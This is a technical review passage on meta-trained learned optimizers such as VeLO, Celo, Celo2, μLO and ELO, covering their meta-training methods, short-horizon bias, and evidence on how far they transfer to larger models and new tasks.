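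$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon_i \left[J(\phi + \epsilon_i) - J(\phi - \epsilon_i)\right].$$

If adding the noise gave a lower loss than subtracting it, the outer loop moves $\phi$ in the direction of the noise. On average, the formula gives the gradient of a blurred meta-objective, in which each point takes the mean value of its surroundings, which removes the jagged detail. This method needs many noisy runs, which Metz and colleagues spread over 1,024 processors in 2020.

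Full runs are also slow, since $\phi$ changes only once per run. Researchers therefore cut each run into short segments and update $\phi$ after each one. But if the comparison starts afresh in every segment, it misses the effect of the optimizer's early behaviour on later losses, and the estimate is biased. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, correct this with a small change. Each pair of runs continues from where it left off, receives new noise $\epsilon_{i,k}$ in segment $k$, and keeps a running total of all its noise so far:

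$$\hat g_k = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \xi_{i,k}\left[L^{+}_{i,k} - L^{-}_{i,k}\right], \qquad \xi_{i,k} = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon_{i,j}.$$

Here $L^{+}_{i,k}$ and $L^{-}_{i,k}$ are the summed losses in segment $k$ with the noise added and subtracted. The estimate uses the total $\xi_{i,k}$ instead of the latest noise because all the earlier noise also affected the optimizee's current state. Adding up the segments gives an unbiased estimate of the blurred meta-gradient for the whole run if $\phi$ stays fixed. In practice $\phi$ changes between segments, which causes some error, but small outer-loop steps limit this error.

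Vicol and colleagues tested the method by meta-training an optimizer on 1,000-step runs cut into four-step segments. The method reached lower losses than evolution strategies did on the same segments, and its results varied less with the optimizer's starting weights.

### Short-horizon bias

When meta-training scores an optimizer over a short run, the optimizer learns to do well over short runs. This is true even of the one-number optimizer. A step size of 0.8 is best after one step, but after ten steps a step size of 1 leaves a mean squared distance about 19 times smaller on the same two tasks. The larger step size also lowers the curvature at which divergence begins from 2.5 to 2, so in this case training over a longer run improves the result on the training tasks but narrows the range of other tasks the optimizer can handle.

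*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied a more realistic case, with noisy gradients and a learning rate that can change during the run. In steep directions, the noise makes the weights bounce around the minimum. Cutting the learning rate reduces the bouncing and immediately lowers the loss, but it also nearly stops progress in shallow directions, where most of the remaining improvement lies. On a problem with 1,000 dimensions, a schedule that minimized the loss one step ahead ended with a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps, while a schedule tuned for the whole run ended at 4.25. This bias toward short-term gains arose only when the problem had both noise and uneven curvature, and training a neural network usually involves both.

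They found the same pattern on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. After 20,000 training steps, a learning-rate schedule tuned over only 100 steps left the training loss more than a thousand times higher than a schedule tuned over all 20,000.

Persistent evolution strategies remove the bias that comes from cutting up a run, but the length of the runs still has to be chosen. Huang and colleagues observe that meta-training keeps restarting from random weights and commonly samples short runs more often than long ones, so the optimizer is trained far more on early steps than on late ones. They instead resumed most runs from a saved point late in an earlier run. This alone made meta-training unstable, so they also had the optimizer imitate a hand-designed one at first. With the same per-weight network and the same four tiny image tasks, accuracy on a large image classifier rose from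 32% to 75%. Longer horizons explain only part of this gain, because another scheme that used imitation and gradually lengthened the runs reached 68%. How far an optimizer transfers therefore depends on the details of its meta-training as well as on its tasks and architecture.

### Transfer before 2022

The idea of training an optimizer predates the hardware that made it practical. In 1990 Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier proposed learning a synaptic rule, a simple formula with a few adjustable numbers for updating each connection in a network. Andrychowicz and colleagues stress that the rule did not use backpropagation, so meta-training had to produce a substitute for the gradient.

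"Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent" (2016) meta-trained an optimizer that received the gradient, using a tiny digit classifier with one hidden layer of 20 units. The optimizer beat tuned hand-designed optimizers on that network, and also when the network had 40 units or two layers, or when runs were twice as long as in meta-training. It failed when the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, was changed from a smooth S-shaped curve to ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero. This change alters how gradients behave during training, though a programmer would consider it smaller than adding a layer.

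In 2017, Wichrowska and colleagues widened the training set to include many small mathematical problems with difficult features such as noise, narrow valleys and badly scaled variables. Although none of these problems was a neural network, the optimizer matched tuned hand-designed optimizers on small image networks. On two large image networks, it matched them for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, then stopped making progress. This is good evidence that some of what an optimizer learns is not specific to one kind of optimizee. However, the designers had built in momentum and gradient scaling, and the optimizer transferred worse without them.

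Metz and colleagues, by contrast, meta-trained their 2019 optimizer on one small image network with many sets of image classes. It trained that network faster than tuned Adam, in both wall-clock time and number of steps. It also worked to varying degrees on deeper networks, other architectures and networks with about 16 times as many weights, so narrow meta-training did not rule out transfer.

In 2020 Metz and colleagues trained an optimizer on about 6,000 tasks, and found that performance on held-out tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew. The optimizer worked at some network widths and batch sizes outside its training range, but it diverged on one image dataset when they were far enough outside that range, much as the fixed step size does at curvature 4. On a larger image network it did slightly worse than Adam with a tuned learning rate.

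The learned optimizer's most surprising success was in meta-training new learned optimizers from scratch, a task unlike any of the 6,000 it was trained on. It performed about as well as Adam for the first 10,000 steps, the length of the runs in its own meta-training, but after that the new optimizers got worse.

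## How well did VeLO transfer to new tasks?

The 2020 optimizer did better on held-out tasks as its set of training tasks grew, so Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) meta-trained VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer", on about a thousand times as many tasks, with about a hundred times as much computation. They wanted a single system that could train nearly any neural network without the tuning that hand-designed optimizers need. VeLO successfully trained several kinds of network that were absent from its meta-training, but it became unreliable when models were much larger, or runs much longer, than those in meta-training.

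### Design and meta-training

VeLO's per-weight network must take little compute to run, so it has only two hidden layers of four units each. Metz and colleagues found that networks this small could do well on a single task but lacked the capacity for many different ones. They therefore added a second network that changes the first network's own weights.

The second network works on whole tensors, which are blocks of weights such as all the connections between two layers. It is an LSTM, a type of network that carries memory from one step to the next. For each tensor, the LSTM takes in summary statistics and outputs the weights of the tiny network that updates that tensor. It produces these weights by blending sets of weights learned in meta-training. A model with a hundred million weights may have only a few hundred tensors, so the LSTM can have 512 units without adding much computation.

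The LSTM's inputs include running averages of the gradients, recent changes in the training loss, and the fraction of the planned training completed. The copies of the LSTM that handle different tensors also share a signal. The user sets only the planned number of steps.

No large collection of training problems existed, so Metz and colleagues wrote a program to generate them. It picked a type of network at random, along with its size, dataset, activation function and other details. The types included image classifiers, image generators, small language models and other learned optimizers. The program then modified some tasks to change how training behaves, for example by rescaling the weights, delaying each gradient by up to eight steps, or replacing exact gradients with estimates from evolution strategies. Most tasks were small, because the program rejected many that would run slowly. The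 simplest image classifiers had at most 128 units per layer and took images no more than 32 pixels wide.

The meta-objective was the training loss at the end of a run. Metz and colleagues estimated the meta-gradient with evolution strategies, training each optimizee to completion for every estimate so that they could measure this loss directly. They rescaled each task's meta-gradient to the same length so that tasks with large losses would not dominate. Runs initially lasted between 200 and 20,000 steps, but the optimizer did poorly on longer runs, so the researchers raised the maximum to 200,000 for a final phase.

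Meta-training took about four weeks on up to roughly 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, for a total of around 4,000 TPU-months. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) estimate in *Celo2* that this was about ten times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. Metz and colleagues had the resources for only one run at this scale, and they adjusted its settings during the run. Their results therefore show what the whole method achieved, but not how much each part contributed.

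### Tasks similar to those in meta-training

The main benchmark, VeLOdrome, has 83 small tasks, each of which takes under an hour on one chip. They come from the same families as the meta-training tasks but have more conventional designs. The smallest of the four grades of shift is a new draw from the training distribution.

Metz and colleagues ran VeLO for 10,000 steps on each task and compared it with Adam, using the best of a range of learning rates for that task. They measured

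$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{steps Adam needs to reach VeLO's final loss}}{10{,}000}.$$

VeLO's speed-up was above 1 on every task, above 4 on about half of them, and above 16 on more than 14%. A single run of VeLO also beat NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam, on over 85% of the tasks, even though NAdamW used the best of 1,000 combinations of settings for each task.

The speed-ups partly reflect a weak baseline. Adam kept a constant learning rate in this comparison, whereas VeLO takes smaller steps near the end of a run, a well-known way to lower the final loss. Metz and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger baselines, including Adam with a decaying learning rate. On a wider set of 109 tasks, the stronger baselines lowered VeLO's median speed-up from 3.25 to 2.18.

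On the worst 5% of tasks in the wider set, VeLO's 10,000 steps achieved no more than about 300 steps of tuned Adam. The 1,000-trial search had a slightly higher average speed-up than VeLO (7.7 compared with 7.1), and it beat tuned Adam even on most of the tasks where the search did worst. VeLO therefore saves a great deal of tuning, but someone able to do that tuning gets more dependable results.

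VeLO did worst on tasks with gradients from evolution strategies and on tasks that involved training other learned optimizers, even though meta-training had included both kinds. Metz and colleagues had hoped to use VeLO to train its own successors, as they had tried to do with the 2020 optimizer. VeLO matched or beat Adam at training some small learned optimizers and made steady progress on the simpler 2020 design, but it quickly diverged when they used it to meta-train a new network with VeLO's own design.

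### Larger models and unfamiliar types

Six further tests came from MLCommons, an industry group that runs machine learning benchmarks. These workloads were much larger than the meta-training tasks, and several involved speech recognition, translation or graph data, which meta-training had not included. The baseline was Adam with a learning rate that rose and then decayed, and Metz and colleagues tried 20 random combinations of its settings. On five of the six workloads, VeLO matched or beat the best of the 20 Adam trials on training loss. On the sixth, a graph network that represents molecules as atoms and the bonds between them, VeLO did about as well as the median Adam trial.

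This result also depended on how much tuning Adam received. VeLO beat all 20 Adam trials on translation, but Adam did better in a later comparison that used 100 trials from a wider range of settings. VeLO's performance on new data was also less consistent than its training loss. It clearly beat Adam on two workloads and matched it on two more, but it overfitted badly on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

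Metz and colleagues then tried types of model that meta-training had left out entirely:

| Model or method | Baseline | VeLO's training loss |
|---|---|---|
| NeRF, which learns a three-dimensional scene from photographs | 1,000-trial NAdamW search | About equal |
| MLP-Mixer, an image classifier with an unusual design | 1,000-trial NAdamW search | Equal or better |
| Faster R-CNN, which locates objects in images | Gradient descent with its usual schedule | Better |
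| Distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one | Published settings | Better |

These are new families with the same input and output format, and VeLO handled them without any tuning. Such transfer may be easier for an optimizer than the task names suggest. VeLO receives gradients, weights and losses, but no direct information about whether the optimizee is classifying photographs or transcribing speech. For VeLO, a new family is similar to the meta-training tasks if its gradients behave like theirs.

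VeLO's performance varied widely even between graph networks. Its weakest MLCommons result was on one, but it did very well on another, which predicted the energies of crystals. There, 46,000 steps of VeLO reached a lower training loss than 184,000 steps of tuned Adam. The network trained with VeLO initially made worse predictions for new crystals than the one trained with Adam, and made better ones only after Metz and colleagues limited the size of the gradients VeLO received.

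Other experiments show that VeLO responds to feedback rather than replaying a fixed schedule. It took smaller steps on larger transformers, as human experts would choose. In one test, Metz and colleagues gave VeLO the loss on held-out data instead of the training loss. When the model being trained began to overfit, VeLO reduced its steps and the overfitting slowed, although meta-training had not used held-out loss.

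When Metz and colleagues plotted the LSTM's outputs for about 100 small tasks, the outputs for similar kinds of task formed clusters. This suggests that VeLO may also be recognizing familiar kinds of task and choosing a suitable update rule from its bank. But similar tasks may simply need similar updates, and we cannot tell from the plot which explanation is right.

### Where VeLO failed

VeLO failed on some tasks that were closer to its meta-training tasks than others on which it succeeded. For example, it succeeded on a speech recognizer, which belongs to a model family that was absent from meta-training, but failed on a vision transformer that differed only in size from the family used in meta-training.

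| Test | What lay outside the meta-training range |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer with 650 million weights, language model with 8 billion | Number of weights |
| Crystal network trained for 200,000 steps or more | Number of updates |
| Continuing a finished run | Starting weights, and sometimes the fraction of training completed |
| Teaching a simulated robot to walk | Where the training data and the loss come from |

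**Model size.** On vision transformers with fewer than about 300 million weights, VeLO matched or beat an Adam setup that researchers had refined for more than a year. It fell behind at about 300 million weights and did notably worse at 650 million. A language model with 8 billion weights was unstable when trained with VeLO. Step for step, it did worse than with an untuned version of Adafactor, another hand-designed optimizer, even though each VeLO step used four times as much data. Metz and colleagues place VeLO's limit at around 500 million weights. Few of the meta-training tasks used models with even 5% of that number.

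Many VeLO runs had already diverged on a language model with 100 million weights because the weights kept growing, which made the network's activations grow too. A small penalty on large weights fixed this, but it gave users a setting to tune. VeLO's design may have contributed to the problem, since it makes each step proportional to the overall size of the weights in a tensor, so growing weights lead to larger steps.

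In the language-model tests, VeLO also lacked some of its usual information, because the software prevented the LSTMs for different layers from sharing their common signal. This restriction cannot be the whole explanation, because VeLO matched a tuned baseline on a language model with 300 million weights under the same restriction.

A cleaner test used three small networks, widened in stages, and trained each version for 10,000 steps. On a transformer, VeLO kept a roughly constant advantage over tuned Adam as the network grew. On an image classifier and an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them), Adam caught up with or overtook VeLO. VeLO's performance on networks larger than those it was trained on therefore depends on the type of network as well as the number of weights.

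On the crystal network, VeLO did far better than tuned Adam in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than Adam and worse than in its own shorter runs.

Before VeLO was meta-trained on runs longer than 20,000 steps, it had similar trouble on some tasks in runs of up to 100,000 steps. Metz and colleagues found two remedies. One was the final phase of meta-training on longer runs. The other was to average the gradients from ten steps before each update, so that a run of 100,000 steps had only 10,000 updates. Averaging left VeLO and the task unchanged, so its success is good evidence that the number of updates caused the trouble. But averaging also makes gradients less noisy, which could account for some of the improvement.

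People often train a finished model further, for example to adapt it to new data. VeLO is poorly suited to this because every model it trained during meta-training started from random weights. Metz and colleagues compared several ways of continuing on 620 tasks. The simplest was to continue past the planned end, so that the fraction of training completed exceeded 100%, and this gave the worst result in 52% of cases. The best method was usually to keep VeLO's memory and give it the new total number of steps.

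Clearing VeLO's memory often caused a jump in the loss, and so did switching from Adam to VeLO partway through a run. In the example shown, switching still led to a lower final loss than continuing with Adam, but using VeLO from the beginning would have lowered it further.

**Reinforcement learning.** The last test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints that earns reward for moving to the right. VeLO's meta-training had included no reinforcement learning. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, VeLO trained a policy that could walk, but it earned considerably less reward than a policy trained with Adam at default settings. When the gradients came from evolution strategies instead, VeLO's policy learned only to stand still.

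About 8% of the meta-training tasks had used evolution strategies to estimate gradients, but learning from reward was new. In reinforcement learning, changing the policy also changes the data it learns from next, whereas the dataset in ordinary supervised training stays fixed. VeLO also uses the training loss to measure progress, and in PPO that loss need not fall as the policy improves. Both differences could have contributed to the result, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

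Moudgil and colleagues later found the same weakness on Atari games, where policies trained with VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score than policies trained with Adam. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites the Ant result as a sign that optimizers for reinforcement learning remain hard to design.

### Do other tests agree?

Rezk and colleagues re-examined VeLO in 2023 and doubted that its performance justified the computing used to train it. They tested it on four MLCommons workloads against several hand-designed optimizers at their default settings. VeLO did not consistently reach better solutions than these optimizers. Its results were also sensitive to the planned number of training steps, which it takes as an input, so they argued that users must tune this number for each problem, contrary to the claim that VeLO needs no tuning.

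They also found that VeLO reduced the training loss no faster than competing optimizers. This seems to contradict the large speed-ups that Metz and colleagues reported, but whether VeLO is faster can depend on how one measures speed.

Metz and colleagues fixed the number of steps and compared the final losses. Another option is to set a target loss and see which optimizer reaches it first. Suppose Adam reaches a loss of 0.5 after 7,000 steps and then stops improving, while VeLO reaches 0.5 only after 9,800 steps but finishes at 0.4 after 10,000. VeLO would then win on final loss but lose on steps taken to reach 0.5.

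VeLO's meta-objective gave no credit for early progress, and Metz and colleagues observed that the loss tends to drop sharply just before the planned end of training. This late drop may explain part of the disagreement. Tuning is a less likely reason, since default settings should have made the hand-designed optimizers easier to beat, unless those defaults already suited the workloads.

A user who wants training to finish sooner can give VeLO fewer planned steps. Metz and colleagues gave it 75% of the usual number on the MLCommons workloads, and VeLO adjusted its updates to the shorter run. But the user can't choose the number well without knowing how many steps it will take to reach the target. The criticism is fair on this point, because VeLO has one setting that matters and its best value depends on the problem.

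A third group tested VeLO on models and runs below the limits that Metz and colleagues had found. Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *PyLO*, compared it with tuned Adam on two tasks:

| Task | VeLO | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 86 million weights, 150,000 steps: accuracy on held-out images | 78.39% | 77.22% |
| Language model, 355 million weights, about 19,000 steps: final loss | 2.89 | 2.91 |

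These advantages are small, but VeLO achieved them on models far larger than those in most of its meta-training tasks. They support the view that VeLO transfers well up to a point, though they are much smaller than the fourfold speed-ups on VeLOdrome.

Comparing optimizers by number of steps also favours VeLO, because each of its updates takes more computation. When Janson and colleagues timed the language model on one graphics processor with small batches, a full training step took about 43% longer with VeLO than with Adam, even after they rewrote VeLO's code to run much faster. The percentage shrinks with larger batches, because the optimizer runs once per batch, whatever the batch size.

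## Why do some cheaply trained optimizers transfer further?

VeLO was meta-trained for 4,000 TPU-months but was still unreliable on very large models. In 2026, Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained a much simpler optimizer, Celo2, in 4.5 GPU-hours, and it transferred further than VeLO in several respects. All four of Celo2's meta-training tasks used a network with one hidden layer of 32 units to classify images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, and no run lasted more than 2,000 steps.

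Celo2 nevertheless trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a task roughly a million times larger than those in its meta-training. Training stayed stable, and the loss was competitive with that of tuned AdamW, a widely used version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. On ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, Celo2 trained a vision transformer for 50,000 steps, 25 times the length of its longest unroll. It reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps. This comparison slightly overstates Celo2's advantage, because VeLO's loss drops late in training. But VeLO, unlike Celo2, had been meta-trained on tasks that included vision transformers and ImageNet pictures. On three Atari games, where VeLO stagnated, Celo2 matched tuned AdamW.

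Celo2's learned part is a tiny network surrounded by hand-designed parts, and those parts might account for most of its transfer. Its wider transfer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it learned a more general rule than VeLO did. To measure how much the hand-designed parts contribute, researchers can remove the learned part and compare the results. They have done this for some of the new optimizers but not all.

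### Steps of a fixed length

For each block of weights $W$, Celo2's network proposes a change $\Delta$, which Celo2 then rescales:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert_{\mathrm{rms}}}.$$

Here $\lVert \Delta \rVert_{\mathrm{rms}}$ is the typical size of the entries in $\Delta$ (their root mean square), so the network controls only the direction of the update, and the user sets its length through the step size $\eta$.

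Gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.8 diverges on a loss with curvature 4. Dividing each gradient by its own size makes every step 0.8 long. If $x$ starts at 1 and the minimum is at zero, $x$ moves to 0.2, then to $-0.6$, then back to 0.2, and so on. The path is the same whether the curvature is 0.5, 4 or 4,000, so no curvature can make it diverge. But $x$ keeps jumping back and forth across the minimum unless the steps shrink. With steps of 0.8, 0.4, 0.27, 0.2 and so on, it gets as close to the minimum as we like. If the steps shrink too fast, it can stop short. Steps that halve each time cover a total distance of only 1.6, so $x$ would never reach the minimum from a start at $x = 10$.

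Fixed-length steps therefore guard against divergence but need a step-size schedule, which people have to choose for Celo2. In the language-model runs, the step size rose during the first 5% of training and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven peak values on each task. The best peak was 0.000464 for a language model with 30 million weights and 0.00002 for the one with 1.3 billion.

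VeLO makes these choices itself. Metz and colleagues found that its steps grow at first and shrink later, without being programmed to, and that its step sizes for different tensors can differ by a factor of a million. This design is more ambitious, but it requires more of what VeLO learned to carry over to each new task.

To measure what each component adds, Moudgil and colleagues trained the 30-million-weight language model with altered versions of the optimizer. The loss was 3.961 without output normalization and 3.812 with it. Adding normalization only after meta-training gave 3.992, slightly worse than leaving it out, so the network has to be meta-trained with it. Letting the network output a magnitude as well as a direction for each weight, as earlier designs did, raised the loss to 3.900.

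Celo2's predecessor, *Celo*, had tried to learn the schedule too. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) meta-trained its two networks on the same four tasks in 24 GPU-hours. One network updated individual weights. The other, an LSTM, took the loss and the fraction of training completed as inputs, and output a single step-size multiplier for the whole optimizee. They tested Celo on 17 unfamiliar tasks, with runs of 2,000 steps, and scored it on each by dividing the final loss of the best tuned Adam run by Celo's. The overall score averages the middle half of these ratios, so a value above 1 means that Celo typically did better than Adam.

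Celo scored 1.20 when its update rule was trained first and then frozen while the scheduler was trained. Training both networks together gave only 0.89, because the optimizer soon overfitted to the four tasks. Without the scheduler, the learned rule scored 0.99, about level with Adam. A learned schedule can therefore transfer to small new tasks, but the Celo2 paper attributes Celo's failures on large ones to the scheduler. So part of Celo2's success came from no longer learning the schedule.

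VeLO scored 1.41 on the 17 tasks, well above Celo. The result shows that VeLO's enormous meta-training helped on tasks like those it was trained on, but it is not evidence of wider transfer, because the 17 tasks came from VeLO's training distribution.

### Rescaled tasks

Task augmentation made the largest difference among the ingredients of Celo2 that Moudgil and colleagues tested one at a time. Without it, the loss on the small language model rose from 3.812 to 4.417.

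The method draws a random number $\tau$ between 0.001 and 1,000 for each run. It divides the optimizee's starting weights by $\tau$ and multiplies the weights by $\tau$ whenever the optimizee uses them. The optimizee's initial outputs stay the same, but it responds differently to updates. In the one-variable example, the loss $\tfrac{h}{2}x^2$ becomes $\tfrac{h}{2}(\tau x)^2$, so the curvature changes from $h$ to $h\tau^2$. A single task can therefore produce curvatures that range over a factor of a trillion, and no single fixed step size for plain gradient descent would suit them all.

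Augmentation also raised Celo's score from 1.07 to 1.20 and helped every other learned optimizer in that comparison. One of them, a plain per-weight network, went from 0.89 to 1.05. Varied training made these optimizers more general without changing their structure, although people had to know which kind of variation to add.

### Wider networks

*μLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) addressed a more specific cause of failure. Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs, and units in a wider network have more of them. Suppose a unit has $n$ inputs, all equal to 1, and an update raises each incoming weight by 0.001. The unit's sum then rises by $0.001n$, which is 0.128 at width 128 but about 8.2 at width 8,192. This is how an update that is harmless in a narrow network can ruin training in a wide one.

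The maximal update parametrization corrects for this by dividing the updates to hidden layers by $n$, so the sum in the example rises by 0.001 at every width. It also sets the spread of the starting weights according to $n$ and divides the output layer's results by $n$. Other researchers had developed it for hand-designed optimizers, and Thérien and colleagues worked out the right scaling for two learned optimizers, one of them with VeLO's design.

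Each optimizer was meta-trained with and without the parametrization, using the same tasks and the same amount of computation. The tasks were to train image classifiers of width 128, 512 and 1,024 for 1,000 steps. The simpler optimizer diverged on classifiers wider than 2,048 without the parametrization, but with it trained classifiers of width 8,192 smoothly, after about 100 GPU-hours of meta-training. A version meta-trained at only one width did worse on wide networks, so variety in the tasks helped here too.

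The parametrized optimizers also handled networks with 16 layers instead of three, and runs of 25,000 steps, where the ordinary versions diverged, became unstable or stopped improving. The theory covers only width. Thérien and colleagues suspect, but are not certain, that steadier activations explain the gains in depth and training length. On longer ImageNet runs, Janson and colleagues found that the parametrized optimizer stayed stable for only 65,000 steps on its own, but for 150,000 with a hand-designed cosine schedule. Adding the same schedule to VeLO helped little.

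Celo2's normalization doesn't remove the width problem, because it sets the size of the typical change to each weight, not the size of the change to the sum. This may be one reason Celo2 needed a much smaller step size on the largest language model.

### Parts taken from Muon

Celo2's last two ingredients come from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a technical blog post, Muon is becoming the preferred optimizer for leading language models such as Kimi K2 Thinking. It needs fewer steps than AdamW, though each step takes more computation.

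Muon starts from momentum, which for a layer's weight matrix is also a matrix. It usually acts strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. Muon makes these strengths roughly equal, a step known as orthogonalization, so that rare directions also get a useful update. It does so with a few matrix multiplications, which change each strength $\sigma$ as follows:

$$\sigma \leftarrow 3.4445\,\sigma - 4.7750\,\sigma^3 + 2.0315\,\sigma^5.$$

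After five rounds, strengths of 0.99 and 0.1 both end up near 0.71. Celo2 applies the same procedure to the output of its learned network.

Orthogonalization makes sense only for matrices, so the documentation of the machine learning library PyTorch recommends a standard optimizer such as AdamW for biases (constants that each unit adds to its sum) and embeddings (the weights that represent individual words). Celo2 follows this practice, so AdamW trains part of every language model that Celo2 trains. Both borrowed ingredients improved the results even when Moudgil and colleagues added them after meta-training, and improved them more when they were present from the start. A version without either ingredient still trained a language model with 124 million weights stably, so its stability at that size doesn't depend on Muon.

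### Practice on late steps

ELO, Huang and colleagues' July 2026 method, changes the meta-training instead of the optimizer. It resumes 80% of runs from the state with the lowest loss in the previous run, just before progress stalled or the loss began to rise, so that the optimizer trains from the point where it last failed.

Early in meta-training, the learner imitates a hand-designed optimizer, called the expert, and this imitation fades out gradually. Both propose updates, and the optimizee receives a mixture that shifts from the expert's proposal to the learner's as meta-training goes on. The learner's score likewise shifts from how closely it copies the expert to how well the optimizee does. AdamW was the best expert for a plain per-weight network, and Muon was best for Celo2. Copying the direction of the expert's updates mattered more than copying their size.

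ELO more than doubled the accuracy of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with the plain network, bringing it close to the 75.9% that Celo2's design reached without ELO. Adding ELO to Celo2's design raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Better meta-training can therefore make up for much of the structure that the plain network lacks. But ELO did this partly by copying AdamW, so the plain network still drew on a human design, through its meta-training instead of its structure.

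ELO with Celo2's design beat tuned Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. On the model with 1.3 billion weights, it beat ordinary Celo2 but lost to Muon. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, and suggest adding the maximal update parametrization.

### What remains without the learned rule?

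Three of these optimizers have a close counterpart that keeps the frame and replaces the learned update rule with a hand-designed one.

| Learned optimizer | Counterpart | Test | Counterpart's result | Learned optimizer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celo | Adam with a learned schedule | Score on 17 small tasks (higher is better) | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| μLO | Adam with the maximal update parametrization | Average rank among six optimizers on the widest networks (lower is better) | 2.60 | 1.60 |
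| Celo2 | Muon | Final loss on a 124-million-weight language model (lower is better) | 3.35636 | 3.35588 |

Celo gives the clearest evidence that training produced something useful, because its learned rule beat Adam by a good margin when both used the same kind of schedule. However, all the test tasks were small.

In μLO, the parametrization contributed more than the learned rule. Adam with the parametrization had an average rank of 2.60 (lower is better), while the same learned optimizer without it had an average rank of 5.20. When both used the parametrization, the learned rule still outperformed Adam, even though Thérien and colleagues had tried more than 500 settings of Adam for each task. Its lead was clearest on ImageNet classifiers of the type used in meta-training. On language models and vision transformers, it only roughly matched the best hand-designed optimizer.

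In the Celo2 comparison, the learned rule made almost no difference. The version in the table multiplies its orthogonalized updates by 0.2, as this variant of Muon does, so the only difference is that Celo2 orthogonalizes the output of its learned network instead of momentum. Ordinary Celo2, which lacks the multiplier, finished at 3.36785, worse than Muon. Adding the hand-chosen multiplier therefore changed the loss about 25 times as much as replacing momentum with the learned rule did. A rule learned from tiny images can still replace momentum in a language model without raising the loss, which is notable. But the network's inputs include three running averages of the gradient, so it could do this by outputting something close to momentum.

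In Huang and colleagues' tests at 1.3 billion weights, Muon beat both versions of Celo2, so the frame did better without the learned rule. The ImageNet and Atari results include comparisons with AdamW and VeLO but not with Muon, so how much the learned rule contributed there is unknown. Present evidence suggests that the frame accounts for most of the ability to keep working when the scale changes greatly, and that the learned rule helps mainly on tasks closer to those it was trained on.

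An optimizer from October 2026 is harder to judge. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) describe an optimizer that stores averages of past gradients over separate periods, some recent and some much older. A learned network gives each average a weight of zero or more, and the weighted sum becomes the update. They meta-trained the network for 0.87 GPU-hours on four optimizees with fewer than 10,000 parameters each, in runs of 160 steps. The optimizer then trained small language models for up to 100,000 steps.

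The learned optimizer reached a final loss of 3.463 on one language model, compared with 3.810 for Adam, and 4.250 on another, compared with 4.268. In the learned optimizer's runs, however, Adam trained the embeddings and the output layer. When the learned optimizer updated every weight, it did worse than Adam on both models (3.889 against 3.815, and 4.299 against 4.268). It also did better than Adam on a vision transformer and on average across nine graph tasks. But Choi and colleagues ran Adam at its default settings throughout, without a schedule, so tuning Adam might have closed some of these gaps.

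Combining the stored averages with fixed weights would isolate what the network learned. The nearest baseline is gradient descent with momentum, which also combines past gradients but always in the same proportions. With default settings, it did about as well as the learned optimizer on the vision transformer (31.2% accuracy at the end of training, against 31.7%), somewhat worse on the graph tasks, and much worse on the language models. The language model comparison is uneven because the learned optimizer was paired with Adam for the embeddings and momentum was not.

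Designers can also make an optimizer more general through the settings they choose. Two groups meta-trained their optimizers only on tiny image tasks but used language models to choose some settings. Moudgil and colleagues compared versions of Celo2, including some with different network sizes, by how well each trained a language model. Huang and colleagues found that restarting only 10% of runs from saved states worked better on a small image task, but they chose 80% because it worked better on the 124-million-weight language model. The Atari games played no part in Celo2's reported design comparisons, so they are a cleaner test of transfer than the larger language models.

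## Can shared weights and symmetries make a learned algorithm general?

A learned optimizer applies the same small network to every weight of the model it trains, so it cannot memorize a separate rule for each weight. In-context learners usually lack this restriction, but designers can make them share weights too. Alternatively, designers can leave the network unrestricted and scramble its training tasks until memorizing no longer helps. Researchers have compared these two approaches on the same image datasets, and both approaches rest on much the same assumption about tasks.

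### How a network memorizes which input is which

Suppose an agent plays two slot machines, and in every meta-training task the left one pays out on 90% of pulls and the right one on 10%. An ordinary recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its state, from step to step. At each step it joins the state, the last action and the last reward into one list $z$, and computes each new entry as

$$h_b \leftarrow \sigma\Big(\sum_a z_a v_{ab}\Big),$$

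where $\sigma$ is a fixed function. Each connection has its own weight $v_{ab}$, so meta-training can make the output for the left machine high whatever the rewards have been. The network then earns 0.9 per pull from the start, the best possible result on these tasks. If someone swaps the machines, it earns 0.1 per pull and never improves. Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021) describe this failure in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*. A transformer can fail in the same way, because it too has separate weights for each component of its input.

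Now give each machine its own record $r$ of pulls and payouts, and let one small network $g$ turn either record into a score. The agent pulls the left machine with probability

$$p(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{g(r_{\text{left}})}}{e^{g(r_{\text{left}})} + e^{g(r_{\text{right}})}}.$$

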